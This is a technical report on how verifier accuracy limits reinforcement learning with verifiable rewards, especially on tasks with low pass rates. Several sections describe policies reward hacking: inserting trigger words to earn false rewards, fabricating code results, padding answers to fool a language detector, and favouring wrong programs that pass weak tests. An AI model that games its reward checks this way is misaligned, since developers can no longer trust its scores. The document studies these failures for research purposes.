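# Reward models, test suites and proof checkers as verifiers: how their accuracy on hard tasks limits the gains from training against them

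## What a verifier does in training, and why hard tasks test it

In language model training, a verifier is any program, model or procedure that provides the reward by scoring the model's outputs. It may be a set of tests that code must pass, software that checks a mathematical proof step by step, or a second language model that grades an essay. The model being trained is called the policy, and each complete attempt it makes at a task is called a rollout. Training makes high-scoring rollouts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

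This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward instead of by copying examples. For language models, the reward used to come mostly from a model of human preferences. In mathematics and programming, developers now tend to use automatic checks instead, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the name to the open model Tülu 3 and the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Automatic checks are attractive because they cost little, need no human labels, and are reputed to be hard to game.

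Verifiers reject some correct outputs and accept some wrong ones, and a policy learns from these mistaken verdicts as well as the correct ones. How much a given error rate harms training depends heavily on how often the policy succeeds, and much of that dependence follows from simple arithmetic.

### The training loop

Most experiments on this subject use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard method trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. GRPO drops that network and instead has the policy attempt the same task several times, then compares each attempt's reward with the average.

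One round goes as follows. The policy produces a group of G rollouts for a task. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), G was 16, and each training step covered 32 questions, which makes 512 rollouts. The verifier then gives each rollout a reward r, in the simplest case 1 for "accepted" and 0 for "rejected". The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

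A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Finally it adjusts the policy's parameters so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and rollouts with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the advantage. (DeepSeek's version also limits the size of each step and penalizes drift away from a reference model.)

If the verifier accepts 8 of 16 rollouts, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each accepted rollout has an advantage of +1 and each rejected one −1. If it accepts only 1 of 16, the mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the accepted rollout has an advantage of about +3.9 and each of the other fifteen about −0.26. A rare success therefore gets nearly four times the advantage of a common one. This is desirable if the success is real, but the formula doesn't depend on whether it is. As Gupta and Joshi point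 out, GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

### Four kinds of verifier

A learned reward model is a network that gives any output a numerical score. Developers usually train it on pairs of outputs that people or another model have ranked. DeepSeek used 66,000 such pairs to train the model that scored DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness.

A test suite runs the policy's program on a fixed set of inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. It does not check how the program behaves on any other input.

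A proof checker such as Lean confirms that each step of a proof, written in a formal language, follows from the rules of logic. It certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement captures the intended problem.

A judge is a language model that reads an output and gives a verdict. It may use a rubric, which is a list of criteria written for one task, or a constitution, which is a set of general principles meant to cover all tasks.

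Developers combine these verifiers. For reasoning tasks, the DeepSeek-R1 team compared final answers with a key and ran programs against test cases; for general requests, it used reward models. It avoided neural reward models on reasoning tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, where a policy earns reward by satisfying the verifier without doing the intended task. A year later, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar division, with rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify and a rubric-guided judge for those that are not. The judge is the policy itself, which is trained to answer and grade together. So the verifiers that rely most on a model's own judgment are used on the tasks that are hardest to check.

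### Error rates, and a number that is not an error rate

A verifier's true positive rate is the share of correct outputs it accepts, and its false positive rate is the share of incorrect outputs it accepts. Its false negative rate is the share of correct outputs it rejects, which equals one minus the true positive rate.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine the two acceptance rates into a single number that statisticians call Youden's index:

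J = true positive rate − false positive rate

A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A verifier that accepts correct and incorrect outputs equally often has a J of 0, so its verdicts carry no information. With rewards of 1 and 0, J is also the average reward for correct rollouts minus the average reward for incorrect ones. Training against a verifier with random errors therefore helps when J is positive and hurts when J is negative.

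Reward precision is a different sort of quantity. It is the share of rewarded outputs that are truly correct. Write p for the pass rate, the share of the policy's rollouts on a task that are truly correct. Then:

reward precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The error rates and J describe the verifier's behavior on correct and incorrect outputs taken separately. Reward precision has the pass rate in it, so the same verifier can have a high reward precision on one task and a dismal one on the next. Doctors know the effect from screening for rare diseases, where most positive results can be false alarms even though the test is a good one.

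### What "hard" can mean

People call a task hard for at least three reasons, and it pays to keep them apart.

A task can be hard because the policy rarely succeeds at it. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) calls a problem hard for a given model if the model almost never solves it even once in a large number of attempts. Hardness in this sense depends on both the problem and the policy, so a hard problem can stop being hard as the policy improves. In the rest of this report, "hard" means a low pass rate unless otherwise noted.

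An output may also be hard to judge, which often but not always goes along with a low pass rate. Finding the prime factors of a large number can take enormous effort, for example, but anyone can check a proposed answer by multiplying. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) compares such tasks to the problem class NP, in which a solution is quick to check given the right certificate, however long it takes to find. On other tasks, checking is as hard as solving. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, look for errors in its own solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The model could solve about 74% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, but it flagged only 12.5% of its wrong solutions.

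The goal itself may also be hard to state. Nobody has a complete specification of a good essay or of helpful medical advice. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* proves that no deterministic verifier can be perfectly accurate where people disagree about the right answer, since any fixed verdict will contradict somebody. A rubric makes the goal more explicit, but Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the policy then learns to pass the rubric as the judge applies it. They separate errors in applying the criteria from shortcomings in the criteria themselves. A more accurate judge fixes only the errors in applying them, because even a flawless judge won't score something important that the rubric leaves out.

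On hard tasks, a low pass rate causes problems by itself, even when the verifier's accuracy hasn't changed. Much of the worry about hard tasks is instead about outputs that are hard to judge and goals that are hard to state.

### Tasks that give no gradient

If the verifier is perfect and all 16 rollouts on a task fail, every reward is 0, so the mean reward and every advantage are also 0. (The standard deviation is 0 too, so implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The gradient, the direction in which the algorithm would adjust the parameters, is then exactly zero, and the policy learns nothing from the 16 attempts. The gradient is also zero when all 16 succeed, but in that case the policy has little left to learn from the task.

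Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, give the probability of such an empty group as

p^G + (1 − p)^G

With 16 rollouts and a pass rate of 50%, the chance that all of them get the same reward, leaving no gradient, is about 3 in 100,000. At a pass rate of 1% it is 85%. In one logged run, which trained Qwen3.5-9B on grade-school word problems in groups of four, 69% of 800 groups gave no gradient. About 55% were all wrong and 14.5% all right. The average pass rate would have predicted far fewer, because pass rates bunch at the extremes. In a measurement with groups of two, the model never solved 57.5% of the problems and always solved 22.5%.

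Making more attempts at each problem helps up to a point. When Nie and colleagues doubled the group size from four to eight, accuracy after training rose from 28.4% to 81.7%. But the number of attempts needed climbs steeply as the pass rate drops. In *CoScale-RL*, Chen, Gao and Wu (2026) calculate the expected number of rollouts that carry any gradient as N × (1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N), where N is the number of attempts and p is the pass rate. For 16 attempts at a 1% pass rate, that is about 2.4. For a problem that the policy solves once in a thousand attempts, they estimate that a stable gradient takes 10,000 or more rollouts. Problems with low pass rates are not rare. When Qu and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct on DAPO-MATH-17K, a standard training collection of mathematics problems, fewer than half of the problems yielded even one correct rollout in 32 attempts.

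Part of this is an artifact of subtracting the group mean. Nie and colleagues also tried a fixed scale, with an advantage of +1 for every correct rollout and −1 for every wrong one, and reached 73.8% accuracy with groups of four. On this scale, a group of failures still produces a gradient, which pushes the policy away from the answers it just tried. That helps when the policy already gives the correct answer some probability. If it gives none, reweighting its own attempts can't produce that answer, and Rad and colleagues find in their model of GRPO that learning on such a task never gets started.

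An empty group wastes computing time but does not reinforce wrong outputs. With an imperfect verifier, a task the policy cannot solve may no longer give empty groups. If the verifier accepts 5% of wrong outputs, 56% of groups of 16 rollouts will contain at least one accepted rollout. These groups all produce a gradient, and every rollout rewarded in them is wrong.

### One verifier on an easy task and a hard one

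A verifier with a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05 has a J of 0.85, which is good by the field's standards. In this example, the policy makes 16 attempts at a task, and we assume for now that the verdicts are independent.

On a task with a pass rate of 50%, an average group has 8 correct rollouts and 8 wrong ones. The verifier accepts 7.2 of the correct rollouts and 0.4 of the wrong ones, so reward precision is 7.2 / 7.6, or about 95%. Groups in which only wrong rollouts earn reward are rare enough to ignore, at fewer than one in 25,000.

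On a task with a pass rate of 1%, an average group has 0.16 correct rollouts and 15.84 wrong ones. The verifier accepts an average of 0.144 correct rollouts and 0.792 wrong ones per group, so reward precision is 0.144 / 0.936, or about 15%.

The result is worse when counted by group. Each rollout has a 0.009 probability of being correct and accepted and a 0.0495 probability of being wrong and accepted, for a total of 0.0585. The probability that the verifier accepts none of a group's 16 rollouts is therefore (1 − 0.0585)^16, about 38%, which leaves 62% of groups with something to reinforce. The probability that it accepts no *correct* rollout is (1 − 0.009)^16, about 86.5%. Excluding the 38% of groups with no accepted rollouts leaves about 48% of all groups in which every accepted rollout is wrong. That is 48 / 62, or roughly 78%, of the groups with any accepted rollout.

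| Pass rate | Correct rollouts accepted per group | Wrong rollouts accepted per group | Reward precision | Share of groups with an accepted rollout in which none of the accepted is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.2 | 0.40 | 95% | under 0.01% |
| 10% | 1.44 | 0.72 | 67% | 14% |
| 1% | 0.144 | 0.79 | 15% | 78% |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | 0.80 | 2% | 97% |

Only the task changes between these rows; the verifier stays the same. When the pass rate drops below about 5.3%, most of the outputs this verifier rewards are wrong. At a 1% pass rate, even accepting every correct output (a true positive rate of 1) would raise reward precision to only 17%. To get back to 95%, the false positive rate would have to fall about a hundredfold, to one wrong output accepted in 2,000.

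Training on the hard task can still work, because a correct rollout is 18 times as likely to earn reward as a wrong one, and that difference adds up over many groups. Rad and colleagues show that, in large groups, the average advantage of a correct rollout exceeds that of a wrong one by J / σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The verifier's errors shrink this gap much more on the hard task. At a pass rate of 50%, the gap is 2.0 under a perfect verifier and 1.7 under the one in the example, a loss of 15%. At 1%, it falls from about 10 to 3.6, a loss of almost two thirds.

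That more hopeful reading assumes independent draws, an assumption that real verifiers often violate. Zhang (2026) stresses in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that when a weak test suite accepts a wrong program, it accepts that program every time. If, in the example, one recurring wrong program makes up 5% of the wrong rollouts, and the tests always pass it and catch every other mistake, the false positive rate is still 0.05 and J is still 0.85. Yet this program now earns reward every time, while a correct one earns it 90% of the time, and at a pass rate of 1% the wrong program turns up about five times as often. GRPO will favor it over the right answer. A false positive is an exploitable error when it is tied to a feature that the policy can learn to produce, as it is here, and such errors can't be detected from J or the false positive rate.

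The base-rate effect appears in real data. Xu and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on three collections of programming problems, using each problem's public tests as the verifier and trusted labels to determine which programs were correct. The public tests rejected a similar share of the wrong programs on all three collections, with 91% on CodeContests, 89% on LiveCodeBench and 88% on TACO. But the share of accepted programs that were wrong was 21% on CodeContests, 24% on LiveCodeBench and 64.5% on TACO, where the model solved the fewest problems.

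Most of that jump comes from TACO's lower pass rate, meaning the share of programs that are correct, and the rest comes from its slightly weaker tests. Since these public tests reject no correct program, the figures imply a pass rate of about 25% on CodeContests and 6% on TACO. If TACO's tests had been exactly as good as those of CodeContests, about 57% of accepted programs would still have been wrong. These are different collections with different tests, so the comparison cannot isolate how difficulty affects a test suite.

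Suppose that the verifier in the example also gets worse on hard tasks, accepting 50% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones. At a pass rate of 1%, reward precision then drops from 15% to about 5%. Judges do get worse in this way, according to work that Gupta and Joshi review, missing many more correct answers on hard problems than on easy ones. For most verifiers it is less clear whether this happens, partly because nearly all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs, while in training the outputs change as the policy does. For each kind of verifier, we therefore need to ask whether its own accuracy also falls on hard tasks, and how that affects the policy trained against it.

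## Experiments that add errors to a verifier on purpose

Researchers often study how a verifier's errors affect a policy by taking a verifier they trust, such as an exact answer key, and flipping some of its verdicts before computing rewards. They know which verdicts they flipped, and they can use the original verifier to measure the true reward, which is rarely possible when the verifier was faulty to begin with.

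The published results seem to conflict. Large error rates barely affect some policies, do lasting damage to others, and make a few collapse completely. Gupta and Joshi argue in their survey that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate, and that most of the conflict arises because the studies used different kinds of error. The simplest theory includes only error rates, but it still explains a good deal.

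### From error rates to learning speed

Rad and colleagues model training on a single task, where each rollout is either correct or wrong and the verifier errs at random. They derive the speed of learning from the error rates in four steps.

First, the verifier accepts a share q of all rollouts, where p is the pass rate:

q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR = FPR + J × p

Since rewards are 0 or 1, their standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)).

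Second, in a large group, a correct rollout has an average advantage of (TPR − q) / σ and a wrong one has (FPR − q) / σ. The difference is J / σ, the gap used in the earlier example.

Third, the model represents the policy by one adjustable number, the log-odds of a correct answer, z = log(p / (1 − p)). Each rollout changes z in proportion to its advantage times the derivative of its log-probability with respect to z, which is 1 − p for a correct rollout and −p for a wrong one. On average, z rises at the rate η × p(1 − p) × J / σ, where η is the learning rate.

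Fourth, a small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. So the pass rate changes at the rate

dp/dt = η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Rad and colleagues write the equation for the share of wrong rollouts. That share falls exactly as fast as the pass rate rises, so their version has a minus sign in front. The factor p(1 − p) enters twice, once because the algorithm learns by comparing correct rollouts with wrong ones and so needs both, and once because a probability close to 0 or 1 barely changes when its log-odds change.

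Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive, so during training the pass rate rises toward 100% if J is positive and falls toward zero if J is negative. If J is zero, the policy drifts without improving.

To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs while randomly flipping the unit tests' verdicts. Each run lasted 1,410 steps with groups of 8 rollouts, and they repeated every setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

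| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |

The experiment clearly shows the change of direction at J = 0. Rad and colleagues also make a stronger prediction, that noise affects the rate of learning but not its "fate", so a noisy run should eventually catch up with a clean one as long as J is positive. The experiment doesn't establish this, because every noisy run was still behind when training stopped. The authors say they remain agnostic about where the curves would have ended.

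Their theory also limits the prediction. Many training recipes use a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference model. With this penalty, the theory predicts that the pass rate settles between the reference model's level and 100%, and that it settles lower when J is smaller. Longer training would then not close the gap.

### How much slower a hard task is

For the example verifier with a J of 0.85, J / σ was about 1.7 at a pass rate of 50% and 3.6 at 1%. But p²(1 − p)² is 0.0625 at 50% and only 0.000098 at 1%, so the speed in this equation drops from 0.106η to 0.00035η. Training with the same verifier is therefore about 300 times slower on the hard task.

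Most of this slowdown would remain under a perfect verifier, where the ratio would still be 127. The 300 also compares gains in percentage points; measured as growth relative to the current pass rate, the hard task is only about six times slower. Even so, the verifier's errors slow training on the hard task more than J suggests. Integrating the equation from a pass rate of 1% to one of 50% shows that training with a J of 0.85 takes about 80% more steps than with a perfect verifier. Scaling the number of steps by 1 / J would give only 18% more, but false positives also inflate σ while correct rollouts are scarce.

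### How a wrong answer can win while J is positive

The full model in Rad and colleagues' paper has many distinct correct and wrong answers, which they call modes, and assumes that the verifier accepts all wrong modes equally often. As the wrong modes become rarer, they also become closer to equally common, while the correct mode that was most common at the start crowds out the other correct ones. The conclusion changes if the verifier accepts one wrong mode more often than the others.

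The following example extends their model and does not come from their paper. Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of correct answers, 95% of answers with one rare wrong pattern, and 5% of all other wrong answers. The policy starts out correct in 10% of its rollouts and produces the rare pattern in 0.1%. The table gives the average advantages for three mixtures of outputs.

| Correct | Ordinary wrong | Rare wrong pattern | J | Advantage of correct answers | Advantage of the rare pattern |
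|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89.9% | 0.1% | 0.55 | +1.61 | +2.74 |
| 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.00 | +0.71 |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | −0.35 | −0.42 | +0.42 |

In the first row J is well above zero, and training shifts the policy from ordinary mistakes toward correct answers. But J compares correct answers with the *average* wrong answer, and that average changes as ordinary mistakes disappear. In the second row the rare pattern is no more common than before, but it now makes up half of all wrong answers, so J has dropped to 0.10. J becomes negative once the pattern makes up more than 61% of wrong answers. Training doesn't settle at a policy that is almost always correct here, because the wrong pattern is the only output with a clearly positive advantage.

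The long-run outcome can take a very long time to appear, though. A pattern that turns up once in a thousand rollouts is absent from most groups, and under these dynamics a rare output becomes more common only slowly, even when its advantage is large. If training ends before the pattern spreads, J will have looked like a good guide.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added errors to a verifier on purpose. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract several decimal numbers, a task that an answer key can check perfectly. Training ran for up to 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using four rollouts on each of 64 problems per step. The verifier made random errors in some runs and systematic errors in others. A systematic error depends on a property of the output, such as whether it contains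 a particular word.

| Error added to the verifier | Qwen, correct at first attempt | OLMo, correct at first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
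| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models answered 20.6% and 16.2% correctly. Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. The systematic false positives in the table were much worse. Two made the policy's performance plateau, and the third destroyed its ability to do the task.

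The collapse could not have been predicted from J. In the runs with only false positives, the verifier accepts every correct answer, so J equals one minus the false positive rate and can never be negative. The "python" verifier made few errors at the start, so its J was high, but training against it still collapsed. A verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random lowered the score by only a few points.

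The outputs show why the two words had different effects. With "Certainly", the model put the word in front of ordinary arithmetic. With "python", it began writing code that it could not run and then made up the result. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by a trigger's conditional advantage, the average advantage of the outputs that contain it, computed from true rewards. They then trained one model for each of roughly 60 three-word phrases. Phrases that were common at the start and tended to appear in incorrect outputs led to collapse. "Reason step by", which appeared in 12.8% of outputs, ended with a true reward of 0.02, as the model just repeated its prompt. Phrases that tended to appear in correct outputs, such as "to the result", led to plateaus instead. "Let me verify" also tended to appear in incorrect outputs, but it was rarer, at 5.9%, and that run reached 0.89 and lost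 almost nothing.

The plateau sets in because, once every rollout contains "Certainly", all of them earn reward and no group gives a gradient any more.

In these experiments a triggered output and a correct one earn the same reward, so the three-pattern example above predicts a tie, which the policy's initial tendencies can break. It also predicts that the exploit should lose if it earns the reward less reliably than a correct answer does. When Egashira and colleagues let "python" earn a false reward only 80% of the time, training was slow but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the policy stopped using the exploit. So rate and structure are less opposed than the survey's slogan suggests. An acceptance rate can predict the outcome if it is measured separately for each pattern the policy can produce, rather than averaged over all wrong outputs.

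That number is hard to get before training. Egashira and colleagues also took the verifier that accepts near misses and halved its range, so that it accepted only answers on one side of the right one. The new verifier made strictly fewer errors, but training against it produced worse policies, apparently because it pushed them toward estimates that were always too high or always too low. When the clean verifier was used on one step in ten, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step.

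False negatives were less dangerous because the policy could learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo padded its answers with repeated English words that confused the language detector. But if a verifier rejects every answer in a domain, the policy has no way around the error and can't learn that domain.

These results come from easy arithmetic with handmade triggers. Errors that occur naturally in test suites, or in a reward model's scores under heavy optimization, may be harder for a policy to find.

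### The case for "good enough"

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, report the most encouraging results. They trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, with 374 problems for training and 90 for validation. Each problem had three tests, and each group had 16 rollouts. Each time a problem came up in the main experiment, a new random draw determined whether they inverted every test result for every rollout in the group.

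Without noise, the policy ended with an average score of 0.890. The point estimates show a loss of less than 1 percentage point with up to 20% of groups inverted, and about 2 points with 30% inverted. With 20% inverted, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Peak scores were about 8 points lower than without noise at 40%, and about 30 points lower at 50%.

Whole-group inversion is a mild error for GRPO. Inverting every reward in a group turns each advantage A into −A, so with a flip probability f the average advantage is (1 − 2f) × A. The average update is therefore smaller but points the same way as long as f is below one half. Inverting a whole group reverses the ranking of its rollouts, whereas flipping the rewards of single rollouts scrambles it. At a 10% flip rate, flipping single rollouts lowered Qwen's peak score from 0.900 to 0.864, while inverting whole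 groups lowered it to 0.891. The 0.864 figure comes from only two runs.

The whole-group noise in the main experiment is also likely to understate the harm that verifier errors do on hard tasks. If all 16 rollouts fail every test, inverting the group gives all of them full marks, which still leaves no gradient. Independent errors would instead reward one or two of the failures and reinforce them, and false positives do the most harm in these groups.

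Errors in real verifiers probably lie between these extremes. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) estimates a within-group correlation of 0.53 for errors on rollouts from Qwen2.5-1.5B. At that correlation, eight rollouts give about as much information about the verifier's errors as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was near zero when the checker only had to normalize formatting, but ranged from 0.38 to 0.69 when it had to parse answers such as fractions and intervals. Gupta and Joshi caution that part of the correlation may reflect how hard each problem is.

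Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that read the program and predicted whether it would pass. The policy trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 0.704 early in training and then declined to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct outputs, but the small one had lower precision. This shows that a high true positive rate is not enough to ensure good training results. The comparison cannot identify which property of the small judge caused the worse results, because each judge was used in only one run and graded a different policy's outputs.

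Lv and colleagues (2025) also found that a model can learn despite many wrong rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, when all the rewards on 40% of questions were flipped, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 75.85% without noise. At 50%, where J is zero, it did not learn. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

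None of these studies concentrates on problems with low pass rates. If a verifier errs independently on 10% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones, 90% of the answers it rewards are correct when the policy succeeds half the time, but only about 8% are correct when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. Tolerance of verifier errors measured on MBPP is therefore weak evidence of tolerance on problems the policy can barely solve.

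### Labels that follow the model's own mistakes

A wrong answer key rewards the same wrong answer to a problem every time, whereas random flips affect all wrong answers equally. Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a key made of the model's own wrong answers and reported accuracy on MATH-500 within 5% of that from correct labels. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked that key and found that many of its "wrong" answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognize that two expressions were equal. Removing 16.4% of the data left 12,769 problems whose labels were actually wrong.

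The policy trained on these labels scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct labels, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on two other sets of competition problems. It did no better than a policy rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. It earned 149% more reward than the policy trained on correct labels, because the answer key now contained answers it already tended to give. When Zhu and Kang allowed several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model.

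J is negative on every mislabeled question, because the verifier rejects the right answer and accepts a common wrong one. Averaging J over the whole dataset hides this.

Mistakes that people make when labeling data also reduce accuracy. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. Five models trained on the original labels were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than the same models trained on corrected ones.

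The results behind Zhu and Kang's "destructive" and Plesner and colleagues' "good enough" are closer than the titles suggest. With 10% of labels wrong, Zhu and Kang's policy lost 1.5 points; with 10% of groups inverted, Plesner and colleagues' policy lost about 0.6. The "destructive" loss of 9 points comes from a dataset with no correct labels. At 50%, whole-group inversion is the more harmful error, with a loss of about 30 points compared with a few for wrong labels. This is probably because half of the mislabeled dataset still consistently trains correct reasoning, while inverting the rewards for each question half the time cancels the signal on every question.

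Plesner and colleagues redrew their errors each time a problem came up, so the errors partly averaged out over many passes. A wrong label, however, stays the same on every pass, so more training reinforces the error.

### Can more compute make up for a worse verifier?

If noise only slows learning, a developer could compensate for a bad verifier with a longer or larger run. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested one version of this idea in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school word problems and added independent random errors to the verifier's judgments. They ran each model once with every combination of six false positive rates and six false negative rates, both from 0 to 50%, and 8, 16 or 32 rollouts per problem, for a total of 108 runs per model.

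More rollouts improved accuracy at every noise level but did not close the gap with noise-free training. According to an equation fitted to the 1.5-billion-parameter model's results, going from 8 to 32 rollouts adds about 7 points of accuracy, while error rates of 40% in both directions subtract about 18. In additional runs, 64 rollouts with 30% noise beat 4 rollouts with none, so a noisy run can outperform a clean one if the clean run uses far fewer rollouts.

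As Mitsuhashi and colleagues say, this is a practical limit on the "rate, not fate" prediction, but it doesn't contradict the theory. They used a KL penalty, and Rad and colleagues' own equations predict a permanently lower endpoint with such a penalty. They also varied the number of rollouts per step, not the number of steps.

### False positives or false negatives?

The studies disagree on whether false positives or false negatives do more harm. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, false positives did more harm at the same J. Mitsuhashi and colleagues conclude that false negatives are more harmful, and that a moderate rate of false positives even helps.

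Their fitted equation gives little support for this. For the larger model, it predicts the best accuracy at 30% false positives and no false negatives, but accuracy at about 30% false negatives and no false positives is within one point of that. Both predictions are about 8 points higher than with a perfect verifier, which looks like an artifact of fitting a smooth curve to data with a steep drop near 50% noise. For the smaller model, the same kind of equation predicts that a 30% rate of false positives lowers accuracy by 6 points, compared with 2 points for the same rate of false negatives.

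Plesner and colleagues also ran a grid of unequal error rates, but they explain that it cannot settle the question because swapping the two rates in their design leaves the advantages essentially unchanged.

The learning equation suggests that the pass rate determines which type of error slows learning more, although Rad and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. One of their two verifiers with a J of 0.3 errs only by rejecting correct answers, and the other errs only by accepting wrong ones. At a pass rate of 1%, J / σ is 5.5 for the first and 0.66 for the second, so false positives slow learning about eight times as much. At 50% the two are equal, and at 99% false negatives slow learning more. The order reverses because a higher pass rate leaves fewer wrong rollouts to accept and more correct ones to reject.

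This fits Rad and colleagues' result, since their policy started at about 13%. It also fits the direction of the difference between Mitsuhashi and colleagues' two models, the smaller of which was less accurate, but this is weak evidence because they ran each setting only once. Egashira and colleagues' results with random errors are mixed, since false positives hurt Qwen slightly more and false negatives hurt OLMo more. According to the theory, a verifier that rejects too much is better than one that accepts too much when the errors are random and the tasks are hard. The experiments support the same conclusion much more strongly for errors that the policy can learn to trigger.

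### When a gain proves nothing about the verifier

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A random reward has a J of zero, so a policy trained on it should have learned nothing. Gupta and Joshi report that the gains from random rewards did not carry over to Llama and OLMo models and mostly vanished on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics competition.

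Researchers still disagree about why random rewards can improve a model. One explanation is that GRPO's limit on step size amplifies habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code. Another is that the model saw the test problems during training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, against 3.8% for a Llama model, so it had probably seen them before. A third is that strong models can improve under random rewards whatever their family.

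Whichever is right, an improvement under a noisy verifier does not show that the policy learned anything from the verifier. A study needs a control run with random rewards, or with rewards for format alone, and a benchmark newer than the model. Zhu and Kang's format control showed that their model learned no mathematics from wrong labels. Lv and colleagues' result is more convincing because Qwen failed to learn when half the rewards were flipped. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, so these checks matter for the whole field.

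### Correcting the gradient for known error rates

If a developer knows how often the verifier errs, it should be possible to undo the errors on average. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways of doing this. Their backward correction replaces each reward r with

(r − FPR) / J

For the verifier with a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05, an accepted rollout now scores 1.12 and a rejected one −0.06. Correct rollouts average 1 and wrong ones 0, as under a perfect verifier. The correction increases variance, because dividing by a small J magnifies every remaining error.

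The forward correction needs only the false negative rate, FNR. It gives accepted rollouts a weight of FNR and rejected ones a weight of FNR − 1, or 0.1 and −0.9 in the example. The average weight is then 0 for correct rollouts and −J for wrong ones, so the expected update points in the same direction as the clean one.

Neither correction works if a developer feeds the new rewards into GRPO. Both are linear functions of the old reward, and GRPO removes any such change when it subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation. Cai and colleagues therefore pass the corrected values directly to the update, so their corrected runs differ from ordinary GRPO in more than the treatment of noise.

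With artificial random errors, both methods came close to training on clean rewards. In a more realistic test, Cai and colleagues used a rule-based answer checker and sent a sample of its rejections to a small language model to estimate the false negative rate during training. The forward correction then raised average accuracy on four models by 1.4 to 2.4 points over training with the checker alone. Wrong estimates of the rate had fairly little effect on the forward correction, but the backward correction got worse when the estimates were too high.

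Cai and colleagues also made the false negative rate depend on the format of the answer. It was 5% for some formats and 45% for others, and the false positive rate was 20%. Without correction, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score fell from 20.3% to 17.6%, although J was at least 0.35 for every format. With the two corrections, it reached 31.2% and 31.9%.

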